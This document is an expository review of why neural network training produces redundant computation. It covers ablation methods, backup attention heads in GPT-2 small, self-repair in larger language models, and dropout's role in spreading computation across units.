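# Why Neural Network Training Produces Redundant Computation

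## What counts as redundant computation in a trained network

A neural network has redundant computation when more of its parts do a job, or could do it, than the job needs. Researchers usually notice this by switching off a neuron or a whole layer of a trained network, which often leaves its answers nearly the same. The redundancy arises during training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, even though training in its plain form includes no instruction to duplicate anything. There are several competing explanations for this. Judging them requires being clear about which kind of redundancy is meant, because the literature uses the word for at least four different properties, and a cause of one need not cause the others.

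### Units, training and the residual stream

A network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of layers of units (neurons). Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and outputs the result as its own activation. In image networks, a unit is usually a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter at every place in the image, so its activation is a map instead of a single number. A direction in a layer is a fixed linear combination of its units, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. A single unit is a direction that lies along one axis.

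Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. For a language model this is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 only 0.11. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step downhill. Doing this over all the data at every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate the slope on a small random batch $B$:

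$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient noise is the random difference between the slope on the batch and the slope on all the data. Unless the trainer adds a penalty on the weights, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if their internals are very different.

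Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, a small network of ordinary units that works on one position at a time. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the traffic between them: each head or block reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, layer $l$ does this:

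$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Each layer adds its attention output $a$ and MLP output $m$ to the stream $z$ without overwriting what is already there. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The final stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, so a researcher can calculate how much each layer contributed to a given logit. The calculation is exact only if the rescaling factor stays fixed, and deleting a component changes that factor.

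### Removing a part and measuring the change

A component is any part that a researcher can remove as a whole, such as a unit, a head, an MLP block, or a layer. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input.

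These ablation methods can give very different results. Suppose a unit has activation 5 on the current input, 3 on a contrasting input and 4 on average, and its outgoing weight is 2. Zero ablation then lowers the output by 10, resampling from the contrasting input lowers it by 4, and mean ablation lowers it by 2, so the unit's apparent importance varies fivefold depending on the method. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, says that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless 0 is the component's natural resting value. Mean ablation can set units to a combination of values that never occurs in the network. For example, if two units' activations always lie on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle.

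Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers, call the midpoint of the unit's two activations $m$ and the difference between them $\Delta$ (contrasting value minus original value), and assign any replacement value $v$ the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the opposite input's value. For the unit above, $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$, so mean ablation has dose 0 and resampling from the contrasting input has dose −1. Zero ablation has dose −4, which is far outside the unit's natural range. It pushes the unit four times as far past dose 0 as the opposite input would, although the experimenter who chose it thought of it as "removing" the unit.

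Measuring the effect of the cut also requires choosing whether the rest of the network may respond to it. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component stays at its original value. The total effect is the change when all later components can respond. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model that shows how much the two effects can differ. In this example, the input is $u = 3$. One component outputs $x = u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$.

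In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$ and $u$ otherwise. The intact output is 3 + 0, and ablating $x$ changes it to 0 + 3, so the total effect is zero. The direct effect, with $f$ held at 0, is −3. In the erasure version, $f$ is always $-x$. The output is 3 − 3 = 0 when intact and still 0 after the ablation, so the total effect is zero and the direct effect is −3. The two circuits have the same total and direct effects, but only the self-repair circuit contains a backup, because the erasure circuit's output never depended on $x$.

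### Four properties under one name

Parallel copies are components that do the same work at the same time in the intact network. Mueller borrows a stock example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it together, and either alone would have shattered it. An event usually counts as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. By that test, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

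Whether ablation misses parallel copies depends on how the network combines them. Suppose two units each contribute 1 to a later unit whose activation can't exceed 1. Removing either one leaves the activation at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. If the later unit instead adds its inputs without a cap, its activation is 2, and removing one copy lowers it to 1, which ablation would detect. Mueller thinks the additive case is the usual one in neural networks, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the fully saturated case in a large language model. The bottle example is therefore more a warning about how ablation can mislead than a description of what researchers have found.

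A dormant backup does a job only when the component that normally does it is removed. The standard example in language models is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help to write "Mary" into the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, and they attribute the small change to eight backup heads.

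Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a completely irrelevant component can get the same value on any score computed for each component from the intact network, whether the score uses the component's activation, the output's sensitivity to it, or the effect of ablating it alone. They instead measure each candidate's importance with the primary heads in place and again with them removed, then rank candidates by the increase. But importance can also increase for components that were already active, as in the saturated example above, where each copy's importance rises from 0 to 1 when the other is removed. Distinguishing dormant backups from active copies requires checking what each candidate contributed before any ablation.

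The concepts of prunable and linearly redundant units come from a separate line of research on why very wide networks don't perform worse than narrow ones. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) calls a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output. This can happen simply because the unit rarely activates, its outgoing weights are tiny, or later layers barely use its output. Units that are prunable individually may not be prunable together, as the saturated copies show. A dormant backup also counts as prunable until the component it backs up is disrupted.

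A unit is linearly redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of other units in its layer. This property describes activations across a dataset, not the effect of removing the unit. With exact arithmetic, the number of non-redundant units is the rank of the matrix of every unit's activation on every input. Real activations are noisy, so Casper and colleagues count the principal components (the directions along which the layer's activity varies most) needed to explain 95% of the variance, and treat the rest of the layer's width as redundant.

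A related tradition defines redundancy as statistical dependence. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) measures how far the joint distribution of several variables is from the one they would have if independent. This measure also depends only on activity.

### One layer, copied in three ways

Casper and colleagues show by construction that a network can have linear redundancy or prunability without the other. Their construction starts from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activity $u$ and whose output weights are $\theta$, so its output is $\theta^T u$. With $u = (3, 2)$ and $\theta = (2, 1)$, the output is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8.

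Copying the layer gives the activity $[u, u] = (3, 2, 3, 2)$, and setting the output weights to $[\theta, 0] = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ keeps the output at 8. Every unit now has an exact duplicate, so half the layer is linearly redundant. The last two units are also prunable, because their output weights are zero. The first two are not prunable. Removing the first unit drops the output to 2, even though its duplicate carries the same information. Keeping the output at 8 requires adding the first unit's output weight to its duplicate's. A unit that is linearly redundant but not prunable can be removed safely only if the remaining weights are adjusted in this way.

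The weight-balancing construction keeps the duplicated activity and sets the output weights to $\tfrac{1}{2}[\theta + b, \theta - b]$, with $b$ a large constant. The $b$ terms cancel in the sum, so the network computes the same function. With $b = 100$, the weights are 51, 50.5, −49 and −49.5, and the output is 153 + 101 − 147 − 99 = 8. Removing the first unit changes the output to −145, while removing its twin instead changes it to 155. In general, removing unit $k$ from the second copy shifts the output by $\tfrac{1}{2}(b - \theta_k)u_k$, which grows without limit as $b$ increases. Even changing the first unit's activation from 3 to 2.9 moves the output by 5.1, compared with 0.2 in the narrow network.

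If $b$ can differ from unit to unit, the formula also covers the earlier construction. Setting $b = \theta$ gives $[\theta, 0]$, and setting $b = 0$ splits the computation evenly, which makes the units additive parallel copies.

| Choice of $b$ | Output weights | Intact output | Without unit 1 | Without its twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| $b = \theta$ | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
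| $b = 100$ | 51, 50.5, −49, −49.5 | 8 | −145 | 155 |

All three layers have the same activity, so any measure of linear redundancy or statistical dependence gives them the same score. They also have the same loss. But they respond differently to damage, and that response depends entirely on $b$. The loss alone doesn't determine $b$, so explaining why networks survive ablation requires identifying what does, as well as why training produces duplicates.

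The reverse case is also possible. If the wide layer has activity $[u, v]$, where the units in $v$ are orthogonal to $u$ and to each other across the data, and the output weights stay at $[\theta, 0]$, then the units in $v$ are prunable but not linearly redundant. They carry new information that the output doesn't use. These constructions show only what is possible. Trained networks do develop both properties as they get wider, in proportions that vary with the set-up, but how they develop them has to be determined by experiment.

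### Superposition and margin

Superposition is easy to mistake for redundancy. In superposition, several features share the same units, whereas redundancy means that several parts do the same job. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Two units can hold three features if the features lie along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Ablating the first unit removes the first feature and leaves the other two as opposite ends of a single axis. A network can have both superposition and redundancy, since a feature spread over hundreds of units may lose little when one is ablated, while that unit also carries a little of many other features. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a suggested alternative explanation for the self-repair they observed, and leave the question open.

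Margin is the more misleading of the two because it affects the measurements directly. The margin is the gap between the logit of the network's answer and the next-highest logit. If the 8 in the row with $b = 0$ is the logit for "cat", and "dog" has 4, then removing one unit lowers "cat" to 5. The network has lost three quarters of its margin but still outputs "cat". Removing the unit's twin as well lowers "cat" to 2, and the answer changes to "dog". Someone who recorded only the answers would have concluded after the first removal that the unit did nothing.

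This applies to the prunability scores in Casper and colleagues. They ablate random sets of units and estimate how many can be removed before more than 20% of the predicted labels on the test set change. They defend this as stricter than checking accuracy, and it is, because a network can keep its accuracy while getting different examples right. But it is looser than checking the logits. A network with wide margins will score as prunable even if every unit contributes to the output, so an increase in prunability could reflect wider margins rather than more redundancy. Measuring the logits, preferably as more and more units are removed, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

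### What an answer to "why" could look like

An obvious explanation for redundancy is that training selects for robustness to damage. But nobody ablates a language model while it is in use, so, as McGrath and colleagues point out, a capacity to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that the benefit arises during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network that tolerates the breakage would do better. Something like this seems necessary to explain truly dormant backups. A component that has no influence on the output, even under small changes to its weights, gets no gradient from the loss, so the loss can shape it only if something switches off the component it backs up during training.

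Redundancy could instead be a by-product of how gradient descent finds solutions. Several parts of a network may learn the same thing because the same errors drive their updates, and the duplicates may stay because nothing removes them. The table above shows why this is possible. Many arrangements of the same function have equal loss, so which one training reaches may depend on the initial weights and the path they took, not on any benefit from redundancy.

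Finally, some of the redundancy may be an artefact of how researchers measure the effect of removing a component. Ahmad and colleagues argue this for self-repair. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the correct answer and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the main component adds, for a net contribution of 2. When the main component is ablated, the later one subtracts nothing, so the output falls by 2 instead of the 3 predicted by the direct effect. The difference of 1 looks like repair, although no component's function has changed. They checked 81 directions downstream of the main ones in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were judging statements as true or false. For 68 of these directions, the contribution changed reliably and close to linearly with the dose, and 52 of those moved against the main signal.

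That is good evidence against a hidden switch that flips when something breaks, at least on this one task and within the range of natural activations, where the relationship is linear. It is weaker evidence against backups, because their scheme defines a counterweight by its slope alone. A component that contributes nothing in the intact network, and steadily more as the main signal weakens, would also qualify, and most people would call that a backup.

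Makou and colleagues found another way that a measurement method can make a network appear to have more copies of a computation than it does. They used an automated search to extract 75 circuits (sets of connections that suffice for a task) from five language models, all for a simple copying task with tokens of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers attributed the differences to the search, which has to keep some connections and drop others that would have worked as well. Counting circuits therefore overstates how many separate mechanisms a network has, although the search could hardly have had so many equivalent options if the network contained only one route.

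These answers can all be partly true, and they can apply to different kinds of redundancy. A proposed cause might make redundancy possible, increase the amount of it, or be necessary for it, and these are separate claims to test. Finding redundancy in a network without the cause refutes only the claim that the cause is necessary. Testing whether the cause increases redundancy requires comparing matched networks trained with and without it.

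## What happens when single units, heads or directions are removed

Much of the evidence for redundancy comes from removing parts of a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports this test on three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10's small photographs, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

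Their main method was cumulative ablation. They set units to zero one after another, keeping the earlier ones at zero, and recorded the accuracy as the number of silenced units grew. They repeated this with ten random orders. Accuracy on the training images starts near 100% and ends at chance level, and the sooner it falls, the more the network depends on the particular units removed.

### Networks that learn and networks that memorise

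The researchers mainly compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its image, so a network can only memorise it. In all three architectures, the networks that had to memorise lost accuracy sooner, although those with more wrong labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer.

Removing units tests only directions aligned with individual units. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to every unit at once, scaled to that unit's normal variation, which pushes a layer's activity in a random direction. The memorising networks were again more sensitive on both the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

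Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network is using. This explanation requires spare capacity but not copies, because a network in which half the units do nothing would tolerate random removals well even without duplicates. The experiment also recorded accuracy rather than logits, so wider margins in the networks trained on correct labels could also have flattened their curves.

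The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one architecture on the unmodified CIFAR-10 data, and the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. They varied the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) to get a spread of results, so it may have caused the differences in both accuracy and tolerance of ablation. In a separate set of 192 networks covering 96 training settings, the rank correlation between tolerance of ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. This strong correlation could mean that well-trained networks leave more units idle, duplicate more computation, or have wider margins.

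In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so the researchers used zero throughout. Although zero is usually considered the cruder choice, it probably did less damage here because units in these networks output zero for every negative input and so often take that value. The networks would have looked less robust if the researchers had used the average instead.

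### Dropout, batch normalization and selective units

Dropout sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step, so it resembles training a network to tolerate the removal of units. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on correct labels and some on fully shuffled ones. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on correct labels kept much more of it, and about the same amount whichever dropout rate they had trained with.

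The researchers had predicted this result, reasoning that a memorising network can protect information against dropout by copying it to a few other units, but gains nothing from more copies than it needs at a given dropout rate. The result fits that explanation, although they did not count copies directly. The comparison also included no network trained without dropout, so it can't show how much tolerance the lowest rate provided.

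Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread over the batch, had a clearer effect. Four CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation than four trained without it. Because the two groups differed only in this respect, the comparison is a better test of a cause than the correlations above, though it again tests what causes tolerance to ablation, not what causes duplication.

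Batch normalization also changed how the units encoded the image classes. The researchers scored each unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Batch normalization lowered these scores, yet it raised the information that individual units carried about the classes, which suggests that more units held a little information about several classes at once.

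The networks were not especially dependent on their highly selective units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Either other units carried the same information as the selective units or later layers made little use of it, but removing one unit at a time can't show which.

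McGrath and colleagues later named this study as one that could be read differently given their own results. If later layers compensate for an ablation, the total effect understates what the removed component was doing, and the most important components may be the ones whose loss the network compensates for best. To check this, researchers have to examine what the rest of the network does after the ablation, which they began to do in language models.

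### The name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

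Three of these heads, called name mover heads, sit in the last few layers, where they attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To check that they copy, the researchers worked out what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Next they removed all three heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that some name belongs here and removes the information about which one. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the removal to break the task.

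When they measured direct effects again in the damaged model, other heads had started writing the correct name. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the repeated name (the wrong answer), and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

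This variety suggests that the backups are probably not just spares. Wang and colleagues note that gradient descent is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, but that parts can look redundant when a test covers only a small part of what the model learned. For example, a head that tracks grammatical subjects and a head that copies names may do different jobs in ordinary text but overlap on this one type of sentence. The researchers hypothesized that dropout during training had made the model robust to broken parts.

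Gong and colleagues studied the same heads again in 2026. On their prompts, the gap between the two names fell by 0.28, or about 11%. As a group, the eight backups were already contributing 0.57 directly to that gap before the removal, and this roughly tripled to 1.68 after it. Their contribution rose gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

Other components might have made up the loss even if the backups' contribution had not risen. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The gap shrank by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

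A control experiment tested whether the backup heads responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. It removed other sets of three heads instead, using the 16 sets out of 5,000 random ones that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. Ranking heads by how much importance they gained after these removals failed to identify the backups, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same ranking scored 0.94 after the name movers were removed.

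### Direct and total effects in a larger model

Results from one task in one small model might not generalize, so in 2023 McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and for each prompt they tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

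They calculated each layer's direct effect on that logit from what the layer added to the residual stream, then compared it with the layer's total effect under resample ablation. They averaged the total effect over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and also deprives later layers of input they may need.

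To find out where the loss was being made up, they calculated the direct effect (DE) of every later component twice, with layer $k$ intact and with it ablated, and added up the changes:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{all } l \text{ after } k} \left( \text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{intact}} \right)$$

Suppose the ablated layer contributed 3 to the logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later MLP block that used to subtract 2 now subtracts 0.9. The compensation is 1 + 1.1 = 2.1, so the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3.

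In that example, compensation restores 70% of the lost logit, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers. They also report that compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes at layer 23 of 32. The 92% measures how closely the later layers' response tracked the size of what the ablation removed, not how much of the damage was repaired. The repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

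Layer 23 is also a poor example of a backup. When it was ablated, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit and lowered it less once that logit was weaker. When the ablated layer came earlier, more of the compensation came from attention layers that increased their own contribution. In one illustrated case, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed.

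A component that suppresses less because there is less to suppress doesn't provide a second route to the answer. Such opposition is also common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The 70% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what backups restored.

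Attention layers compensated in this model even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had proposed as the cause. The effect therefore doesn't depend on dropout, and it isn't limited to GPT-2 or to sentences about two names.

### Removing several parts at once

If a network works as well without a component, then the remaining components suffice for the inputs and the measure used in the test. Nothing stronger follows. The component may be idle, it may have an active copy, or something else may have changed to make up for it. Removing components together narrows this down. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the losses from removing two parts separately and $D_{AB}$ the loss from removing both. The excess is

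$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

The table gives this value for simple circuits. In each case where the parts affect the output, it is 4 when both are present and 0 when both are removed.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part does anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part alone is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Each part adds half the output | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
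| A feeds B, and the output needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The loss from removing both parts exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone only when one part can stand in for the other. Such an excess is therefore better evidence of redundancy than a small loss from removing one part, which also occurs when that part is idle. The test misses copies that simply add their outputs, because they produce no excess, and it can't distinguish two active copies from one working part with a dormant backup.

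Removing two parts together can also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects when the parts are not redundant. Suppose two independent parts each add 3 to the correct answer's logit, and that logit is 4 above its nearest rival. Removing either part leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, but removing both makes it wrong. Accuracy shows an excess even though the logit losses add up, at 3 for each part alone and 6 for both.

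Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to sort lists of 3 to 7 integers. Ye then tested them on lists of 8 to 11, counting an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. Some components had large gradients but ranked low in importance when ablated alone. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a network together lowered it by 43.8.

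The joint loss should be compared with the sum of the losses from removing each component alone. Ye compares it with the loss from a single component when describing it as 14 times what the individual results predict. Ye counts 35 heads of this kind across the ten networks, an average of 3.5 per network. If those are the components removed, the single losses add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that sum.

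A fourfold excess is still considerable, but it varied a lot between networks. In one, joint removal lowered accuracy by 73 points, to zero, while separate removals on average raised it slightly. In another, separate removals lowered accuracy by 9 points each and joint removal lowered it by 14, less than the sum for even two components. Ye selected the components partly because removing them alone did little harm, which biases the losses from single removals downwards. Since one misplaced number makes a whole list wrong, some of the excess may also come from eroding margins.

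The name movers provide cleaner evidence, because Gong and colleagues worked with logits. Removing the three name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Single ablations therefore clearly understate the combined effect of these heads in this circuit.

It is less clear how typical the circuit is. Gong and colleagues ran twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of mechanism. In each, they checked whether the heads that gained importance after a removal were also the heads that did the repair, as judged by freezing them. The agreement was positive in eleven of the twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Outside the well-studied example, a head's gain in importance only weakly predicts whether it does the repair.

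### Removing a whole group of related heads

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, so testing every combination is impractical and researchers have to choose which sets to remove. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the lead author of the name mover study) chose sets using only the model's weights. He calculated how well each head's output directions line up with the directions that later heads read from, then grouped strongly connected heads.

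One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. To measure this copying, Wang gave the model the same sequence of 128 random tokens twice in a row and calculated how much the loss fell on the repeat. Random tokens are unpredictable, so any improvement has to come from copying.

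Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages eliminated 94.7% of the improvement. Fixing only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8%. Fixing random sets of five heads, with the same number in each layer as the induction heads, eliminated a median of 1.9%, which rules out the explanation that fixing any five heads would do similar damage.

More than a third of the copying ability survived without the induction heads, which researchers associate with copying, and most of what survived depended on other heads in the group. Wang describes those heads as nearly inert individually and regards them as redundant machinery. The figures are evidence that other heads can copy, but they don't show whether those heads were already copying in the intact model or only began once the induction heads were gone.

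The original name mover study found a similar but rougher result for MLP blocks. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block after the first, but it failed when they removed all eleven together. There was no matched comparison, so the failure may reflect redundancy or simply the damage from removing so many blocks at once.

They also searched for larger sets of heads whose removal affected their 26-head circuit and the whole model differently. The gap between the two reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit, which already included the eight backup heads, was therefore still missing components that matter when other heads are removed.

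### Where networks do break

Some behaviours have no comparable substitute. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four open models predict whether a sentence should continue with a living agent or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, but "The victim was blinded by the" could easily continue with an object. They ranked the connections between components by estimated influence and added them until the set reproduced 85% of the models' preference.

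Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections for this behaviour, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. Random sets of the same size did not restore the behaviour when kept or cause similar damage when removed. Punzo and colleagues report that the circuits are both necessary and sufficient. This is evidence against an adequate backup outside the circuits, because such a backup would have preserved the behaviour. It does not show how much duplication there is inside the circuits, which include up to 13% of all connections and so could contain a lot.

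Single components can also be indispensable. Removing a single MLP block from GPT-2 small harmed the name task only when it was the first block. The animacy study also ranked the first MLP block among the most important components in all four models, and by far the most important in GPT-2 small. In the Chinchilla model, ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly to the output. Later layers depend on the early layers' output, and little else in the network can replace it.

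Of the parts tested in Wang's 2026 study, the models depended most on a few directions in the residual stream. These are coordinates with far larger activations than the rest. Wang deleted the two largest from the input of every layer and again before the final output, in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.8 to 8.4, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of between 6 and about 4,400. Deleting two random directions raised the loss by at most 0.2.

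In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, those two coordinates are 0.05% of the stream's width, and deleting them did the most harm. The experiment is more severe than it sounds because deleting a coordinate everywhere removes it from every component that uses it, which amounts to a joint ablation across all layers. Setting unusually large activations to zero may also push the model far outside its normal range and change the factor that rescales everything else in the stream. Replacing the coordinates with their averages would show how much of the damage comes from losing information.

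Deleting random directions can also do damage. Wang excluded GPT-Neo-125M from this comparison because deleting two random directions removed 60% to 98% of its ability to copy.

Wang also looked for two directions that matter specifically for copying, again using mainly the weights. Among the directions that most heads read from and write to, he chose the two most associated with a token's position in the text. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of the copying improvement in all six models. In the Pythia models, it also raised the loss on ordinary prediction by 8.1 to 9.7, damage so severe that copying would be expected to fail too. The effect was more selective in GPT-2 small, where copying fell by 92.3% and the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6.

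GPT-2 small can keep over a third of its copying ability after losing its five induction heads, but hardly any after losing two of 768 directions. Heads that can replace one another may still all rely on the same few directions, in which case extra heads give no protection when those directions are removed.

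## Dropout as a cause of redundancy

Dropout is the most direct explanation for why networks still work after parts of them are ablated. It sets random activations to zero at every training step, so a network that relies on any one of them sometimes loses it and makes a larger error. Gradient descent lowers the average error, which it can do by spreading computation over several units so that losing one raises the error less.

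The argument has three premises. Dropout has to remove the same kind of part whose duplication needs explaining, relying on a single part has to increase the training loss, and training has to reduce that loss by spreading the computation across several parts. The second premise is the easiest to check because a simple case has an exact formula.

### The cost of relying on one unit

Take an output that is a weighted sum of units, $\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with the squared loss $(y - \hat{y})^2$. Dropout at rate $p$ multiplies each contribution $w_i x_i$ by a random number $m_i$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. The rescaling keeps the average of $m_i$ at 1. Its variance is

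$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The units drop out independently, so their variances add, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \sum_i m_i w_i x_i\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \sum_i w_i x_i\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

The first term is the loss without dropout, and the second is a penalty that depends on how the output is divided among the units. Suppose the correct output is 1 and $p = 0.1$, so that $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9. If one unit supplies the whole output, the penalty is 0.111. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the output is 1.111 nine times out of ten, for a squared error of 0.0123, and 0 otherwise, for a squared error of 1, which averages to 0.111. If ten equal copies supply 0.1 each, their squares sum to 0.1 and the penalty is 0.0111.

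With $n$ equal copies, the penalty is $1/n$ of what it is with one. Going from one copy to two reduces it by 0.056, but going from nine to ten reduces it by only about 0.001. The incentive to add copies therefore shrinks quickly, and training should produce only a few if the network has other uses for its units. A higher dropout rate strengthens the incentive. At $p = 0.5$, the penalty with one copy is 1, and a second copy reduces it by 0.5.

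Training could also lower the loss by shrinking the single unit's output. If the unit outputs 0.9 instead of 1, the expected loss at $p = 0.1$ falls from 0.111 to 0.1, the lowest possible with one unit. This reduces the loss much less than a second copy would, but it doesn't need another unit.

The formula covers only copies that add their outputs, because no unit in a plain sum can adjust when another is missing. Suppose instead that a second unit outputs 0 while the first is present and supplies the full output when the first drops out. If both units have a dropout rate of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.022, compared with 0.056 for two equal copies. Dropout can therefore favour dormant backups even more than active copies, provided that the backup can detect when the first unit is missing. The loss can't shape a backup that never acts, but dropout regularly switches off the first unit, so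 the backup does act during training.

In *Understanding Transformer Encoder-Decoder Representations through Bernoulli Dropout*, Chen (2026) tries to prove a similar result for a model choosing between many tokens. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much dropout can change the match between the model's final vector and each token's vector. Spreading the final vector evenly over 100 coordinates instead of one makes this limit ten times smaller.

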